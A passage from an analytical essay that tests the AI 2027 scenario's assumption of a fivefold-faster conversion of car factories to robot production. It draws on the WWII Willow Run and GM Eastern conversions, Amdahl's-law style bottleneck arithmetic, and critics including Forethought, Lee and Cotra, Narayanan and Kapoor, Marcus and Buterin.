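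In the same interview, Kokotajlo pointed out that the best people at a job are often far better than those at the 90th percentile, who are noticeably better than average. He took this wide gap as a sign that the best people haven't reached any hard limit. So if Musk can build up an industry twice as fast as other leading industrialists, he reasoned, a superintelligence should be at least twice as fast as Musk. That would make it at least four times as fast as the other industrialists, and the team guessed five.

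The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* defends the same kind of reasoning for other skills, such as forecasting and persuasion. On this view, it would be odd if the best human so far were as good as anything could be. That seems right, but it gives no reason to think the limit is twice Musk's speed rather than 1.2 times or ten times. The argument is also only about how skilled managers could be, so it leaves open how much of a conversion depends on their skill.

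Rodriguez had a different doubt, which was that people could do many things with car factories but don't, because those things aren't a priority or don't pay. Kokotajlo replied that superintelligence would make robots a priority, since a country without a robot army would lose wars to a country with one. He added that investors who had already made a fortune from superintelligence would be eager to fund its next projects.

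Like Alexander's arms race argument, this is a reason to expect a conversion effort as large as the wartime one, but not one five times faster. Without wartime motivation, the AIs would start from a slower baseline.

### Are the bottlenecks already priced in?

Rodriguez then asked about lobbyists, regulation and people's slowness to adopt new technology. Kokotajlo said he expected these to slow things down "enormously", which was why the build-up takes a whole year in AI 2027. When she raised regulation again, he suggested that the wartime precedent already accounted for it, because the war effort faced all these bottlenecks too and people overcame them with time and effort. He argued that if superintelligence is better at overcoming bottlenecks in general, one should simply apply the multiplier.

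He is right that Willow Run's 36 months include the time Ford spent waiting for machine tools and aluminium, so adding those delays again would count them twice. But dividing 36 by five assumes that the waits would also shrink fivefold, which is what is disputed.

Kokotajlo allowed for one kind of exception, a specific bottleneck that even superintelligence couldn't get past. He had looked into several minerals that people had suggested, and none came close to changing his conclusion. The bottleneck may instead be machinery. There is plenty of steel to make reducers, the scarcest parts of a humanoid, but suppliers need time to install the machines that cut and grind the gears. This kind of bottleneck wouldn't stop the robot build-up, but it could easily delay it.

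### Forethought's tenfold gain

Forethought estimates that the physical economy could produce about ten times more if AIs directed human workers, before robots replaced any of them. It gets this figure by multiplying three gains.

| Source of the gain | Size | Forethought's evidence | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | About 2x | American labourers earn $13 to $26 an hour, and the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average | Pay also depends on location and experience |
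| Better-run organisations | About 3x | Top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm | Top firms may also have better products and machines |
| More manual workers | About 2x | None, beyond the expectation that office workers will switch to manual jobs | New workers need machines to work with |

Multiplying the three factors (2 × 3 × 2) gives a twelvefold increase in output, which Forethought rounds to ten, though it isn't confident about any of them. If each gain were half as large, so that workers became 50% more productive instead of 100%, firms doubled their productivity instead of tripling it, and the manual workforce grew by half instead of doubling, output would rise by a factor of 4.5.

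Forethought acknowledges that AI could help workers exceed today's best human performance, which would raise the estimate. But it also assumes that an average firm under AI direction could match a top firm, and part of what makes a top firm productive may be its equipment. An AI could tell a worker how to get the most out of a worn lathe, but the wear would still limit what the worker could do with it.

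Applying the tenfold gain to the wartime record does not show that a factor of five is cautious, for two reasons. First, the wartime record already includes some of the gain. By the end of 1942, GM's Eastern Aircraft Division employed twice as many people as its five plants had at their peacetime peak, so its 27 months already reflect a doubling of the workforce. Excluding that doubling lowers Forethought's estimate from twelve to six.

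More importantly, higher output doesn't imply faster conversion. A factory with better workers and managers might make six times as many gearboxes a month, but its new grinding machines wouldn't arrive six times sooner. Forethought doesn't claim they would, and thinks building factories in weeks, about 50 times faster than now, would probably require significant technological progress.

### How much waiting limits the factor

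A commenter on *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a Forethought podcast episode about the same research, wrote that the bottleneck in manufacturing has always been tooling and supply chains rather than design. Better planning can't make concrete cure faster or a ship cross the Pacific sooner.

Suppose that a project takes 36 months, about as long as Willow Run. Some of those months are compressible, meaning that better management could shorten them, and the rest are fixed. If *c* is the number of compressible months, and AIs do that part of the work *k* times faster, then

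new length = (36 − *c*) + *c*/*k*

and the speed-up factor is 36 divided by the new length. However large *k* gets, the fixed months remain, so the factor can never exceed 36/(36 − *c*). Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, and use it to work out how much a program gains from extra processors.

| Compressible share | Compressible months | Fixed months | Factor if AIs do the compressible part 10 times faster | Greatest possible factor |
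|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 9 | 27 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Half | 18 | 18 | 1.8 | 2 |
| Three-quarters | 27 | 9 | 3.1 | 4 |

If half of the project is compressible, AIs can't achieve Alexander's factor of three, even if they do their half instantly. That would require a compressible share of more than two-thirds. AI 2027's factor of five would require more than four-fifths, and no row in the table has a share that large.

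The wartime records don't divide the time in this way, so the true share is a matter of judgement. Many waits are short. Concrete reaches its design strength in about four weeks, and a container ship crosses the Pacific in two or three. But the fastest new factories in China take six to nine months to build, according to Epoch AI. A 36-month project sped up fivefold would take 7.2 months, so building a single new reducer plant at today's fastest human pace could use up all of that time before the plant made any reducers.

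Tests for wear are also hard to shorten. To find out whether a robot hand survives six months of continuous use, engineers can run one for six months. They can also wear it out faster under heavier loads, but then they have to assume it would fail the same way in normal use. Testing a thousand hands at once gives a better estimate of how often they fail, but it doesn't show in the first month what will happen in the sixth.

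However, a wait lengthens a project only if it holds up everything else. GM's Tarrytown plant spent months searching for a large hydraulic press, until December 1942, but the search did not delay its first set of aircraft wings, which the plant finished on 1 October.

Eastern also spent much of its 27 months redrawing parts, training workers and replacing improvised methods with better ones, which are the kinds of work that AIs should speed up most. So for a conversion like Eastern's, a compressible share above two-thirds is believable, which would make a threefold speedup possible. A share above four-fifths is harder to believe, especially if suppliers have to build new factories.

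### Can AIs shorten the fixed part?

Defenders of a high factor can reply that a clever planner would eliminate some of the months that the calculation treats as fixed. The project in the bottom row of the table has nine fixed months, and if the AIs found a way around three of them, the greatest possible factor would rise from four to six.

A company with a million capable planners could speed up conversion by ordering machines, training workers and signing up suppliers before it had finished the design. The design might then change, though, as the B-24's did while Ford was making its steel dies. Superintelligences might get the design right sooner, but the more they did in parallel, the more work they would lose when a test went badly.

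Superintelligences could also design the robot around parts that are easy to get, in line with Alexander's reply to Patel about bottlenecks. A robot with simple grippers and fewer reducers would be less capable, but factories could start making it earlier. This is probably the most effective way to avoid waiting for parts, because it relies on engineering skill, which superintelligences would have in abundance.

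OpenBrain could also shorten the wait by paying suppliers to serve it first and by buying used machine tools from other companies. This might remove most of the wait for one plant, but it would work less well for twelve plants at once, and even less well if China were bidding for the same machines. In Binder's model, the build-out still takes years, however much investors pay for machine tools.

Finally, robots could join the work. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that everything would go faster once robots were doing most of it. They could at least work longer hours. Running day and night would have given Willow Run just over 50% more working hours in April 1944. But the first plants to convert would have to rely on robots that already existed. AI 2027 supposes that Tesla and other companies will have large fleets by then, which would help. Without those fleets, robots would mostly speed up the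 production ramp and later conversions.

### Lee's ten to twenty years

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, expects all of this to take much longer. He debated Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, in Asterisk magazine. Their debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, is about when AIs and robots could keep themselves going and growing if every human died. Cotra thinks they will more likely than not reach that point within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty.

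Lee's reasoning is partly about manufacturing. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype robot with all the abilities of a human to 100 million or a billion robots that are cheap and easy to repair. He bases this on machines he has written about. Six years before the debate, he visited Starship, whose small wheeled robots deliver lunch on a university campus. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Waymo now has self-driving cars, but he expects it to need years to replace most taxis.

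Lee's estimate is less pessimistic than it sounds. Going from one prototype to 100 million robots takes nearly 27 doublings. The number of robots would have to double every four and a half months to get there in ten years, or every nine months to get there in twenty. Humanoid makers are now doubling their output about every eight months, so Lee is in effect predicting that growth like today's will continue for up to two decades. His figure is also far more robots than the AI 2027 scenario requires. At a million a month, the factories in that scenario would take more than eight years to make 100 million.

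Lee's examples don't include superintelligence or wartime urgency either. He said Starship's profit margins were thin, which would be reason enough for it to grow slowly. His examples show how quickly companies expand when customers are only moderately interested, but AI 2027 assumes very different conditions.

Lee's point about repairs is harder to answer. If factories made a million robots a month and each wore out an elbow motor after a week, only about 230,000 would be working at any time unless someone repaired them. Lee compares reliability to self-driving software, which handled 99% of situations correctly ten years ago, but nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%.

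Cotra replied mainly that robots are useless today because of their brains, not their bodies. If so, superintelligence would make existing humanoids useful almost immediately, and companies could build more of a design they already knew how to make. Lee thinks the hands, balance and durability aren't good enough. But he conceded that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks, perhaps after people redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs. He also said that rapid growth in the number of humanoids would be a sign that he was wrong, even if the robots weren't amazing. Manufacturers shipped more than twice as many in the first nine months of 2026 as in all of 2025, so by that test he should already be a little less confident.

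They also disagreed about tacit knowledge, workers' unwritten know-how. Lee imagined that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and the textbooks. He thought it might take the rest of humanity decades to get the factories running again. Cotra answered that companies would already have trained AIs to do those workers' jobs, because doing so would be profitable, and that capable AIs could learn the rest by trial and error.

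Eastern had this problem in 1942, when it had to copy aircraft from Grumman's loose drawings. AIs would have the same trouble with the people who make reducers, unless those people had spent the previous few years working alongside AIs that recorded what they did. Cotra may well be right that this will happen in chipmaking, where the rewards are enormous, but it is less likely in a small gear company.

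Neither of them discussed converting car factories. But Lee, the most prominent sceptic about robots, did say that people with cameras and earpieces could in theory carry out an AI's instructions for a whole society, ten years or more before robots could replace them. He therefore accepts that Kokotajlo's coached workers are possible, but doubts that they would put up with being directed this way.

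### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who expect AI to spread as gradually as earlier technologies did, object to AI 2027 on other grounds. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish inventing a new method from turning it into useful products, and both from the spread of those products through the economy. That spread depends on how fast people and organisations can change, so faster AI research wouldn't necessarily speed it up.

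"AI as Normal Technology" draws its evidence largely from fields where errors can do serious harm. It covers about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether someone will commit another crime. Most still rely on simple statistical methods that are decades old. A more complex tool that hospitals adopted to detect sepsis missed two-thirds of cases. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because safety concerns limited how many cars companies could put on the road to collect data at each stage.

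The AI Futures Project replied that the boldest adopters will set the pace, not the most cautious. One study found that 76% of doctors were using ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, mostly without asking anyone, even though hospitals may be slow to buy prediction software. In AI 2027, the adopters who matter most are the AI companies themselves, the government and the military. The AI Futures Project also argued that self-driving has taken two decades because today's AIs need so much data. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and future AIs might need far less data than today's.

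This is a good reply about software, but it doesn't apply to factories. A doctor can start using a chatbot in a minute without telling anyone, but a company can't retool a plant that way. The AI Futures Project more or less admits this when it says that AI faces more barriers in industry, "especially if this requires building robots and retrofitting factories". It doesn't think these barriers are insurmountable, and it expects AI to help with both the engineering and the bureaucracy. But saying that the barriers can be overcome is a much weaker claim than saying that conversion would be five times faster.

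The objection from slow adoption is weaker for car plants, because OpenBrain could buy the plants it wanted and run them as it liked, without persuading the whole car industry to adopt anything. The objection applies more to suppliers. There are far more of them, and each would have to decide to either drop its existing customers or expand.

The war suggests that reluctance of this kind would probably delay the start of conversion without slowing the conversion itself. In December 1940 Reuther proposed using car plants to make aircraft, and the companies were still making cars thirteen months later. Eastern's 27 months don't include that delay, because they began only when GM set up the division. A forecast could therefore be right about the factor of five and still be wrong by a year about when conversion would finish.

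The two teams have since tried to narrow their differences in a joint article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), but they still disagree about speed. Kokotajlo's team expects AI to transform the world radically within a decade, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual, year-on-year growth. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor explain why a middle ground is hard to find.

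### What reviewers of AI 2027 say about factories

Most published criticism of AI 2027 is about AI, not manufacturing. Few critics mention converting factories, and none of those cited below estimates how long it would take.

| Critic | Main disagreement with AI 2027 | On converting factories |
|---|---|---|
| Gary Marcus | AI won't advance that fast | Says the scenario trivialises it |
| Patel | A robot economy would take about ten years, not one | Doubts the comparison with bombers |
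| Max Harms | Events will be messier and slightly slower | Nothing on the rate |
| Inference Magazine | AI won't speed up research that much | Nothing |
| Vitalik Buterin | AIs couldn't easily kill everyone | Grants the build-up for the sake of argument |
| Cotra and Lee | Not a review, and they disagree with each other | Nothing |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | People will adopt AI slowly | Their general argument would apply |

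The most direct comment comes from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry. In *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, he quotes the calculation that a tenth of the car factories might make 100,000 robots a month. He says it "entirely trivializes the challenges in turning a car factory into a robot factory" and that its numbers have no basis.

He is right about the assumption of one robot per car, though the figure for cars is sound. But he makes the comment in a footnote and doesn't say what the challenges are or how long they would take to overcome. In the rest of his article, he argues that AI won't arrive on schedule, which is irrelevant to how fast superintelligence could convert a factory if it did arrive.

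Max Harms, who wrote MIRI's response, agrees with much of the scenario but expects things to go slightly slower, because he thinks the AIs will run into more bottlenecks and find them harder to ease. He doesn't say which bottlenecks would affect factories. He questions the emphasis on humanoids, since there are already billions of people who can follow instructions quite well. He expects other body shapes to be more common, such as four-legged robots with wheels for feet. If he is right, the AIs would need fewer humanoids in the first year, and the hands would matter less.

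The main argument in Inference Magazine's review has the same form as the one about fixed months, though the review doesn't discuss factories. AI 2027 assumes that superhuman programmers would make AI research five times faster. The reviewer expects it to be between 20% faster and three times faster, because researchers spend much of their time waiting for computers to finish experiments. The reviewer also asks why companies haven't already hired people to make better use of those computers, if doing so would save so much.

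The same question applies to World War II, since Ford and GM had strong reasons to eliminate delays and plenty of money to do it.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, accepts AI 2027's technology for the sake of argument in *My response to AI 2027* (Vitalik, 2025). He argues that people could use the same technology to defend themselves. If the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest should be able to put sensors and air filters in everyone's buildings. He therefore assumes fast construction and gives no evidence for or against it.

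One commenter, Tom Davidson of Forethought, did question the speed. Replying to *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025), a forum post that reproduces Buterin's essay, he mentioned in passing that rolling out physical infrastructure would take several years. He concluded that an AI six months behind the leader could still help defend humanity. The replies to him were about whether rival AIs would gang up on people, and none addressed infrastructure. Davidson meant infrastructure across the whole economy, so his several years don't rule out converting a few car plants much sooner.
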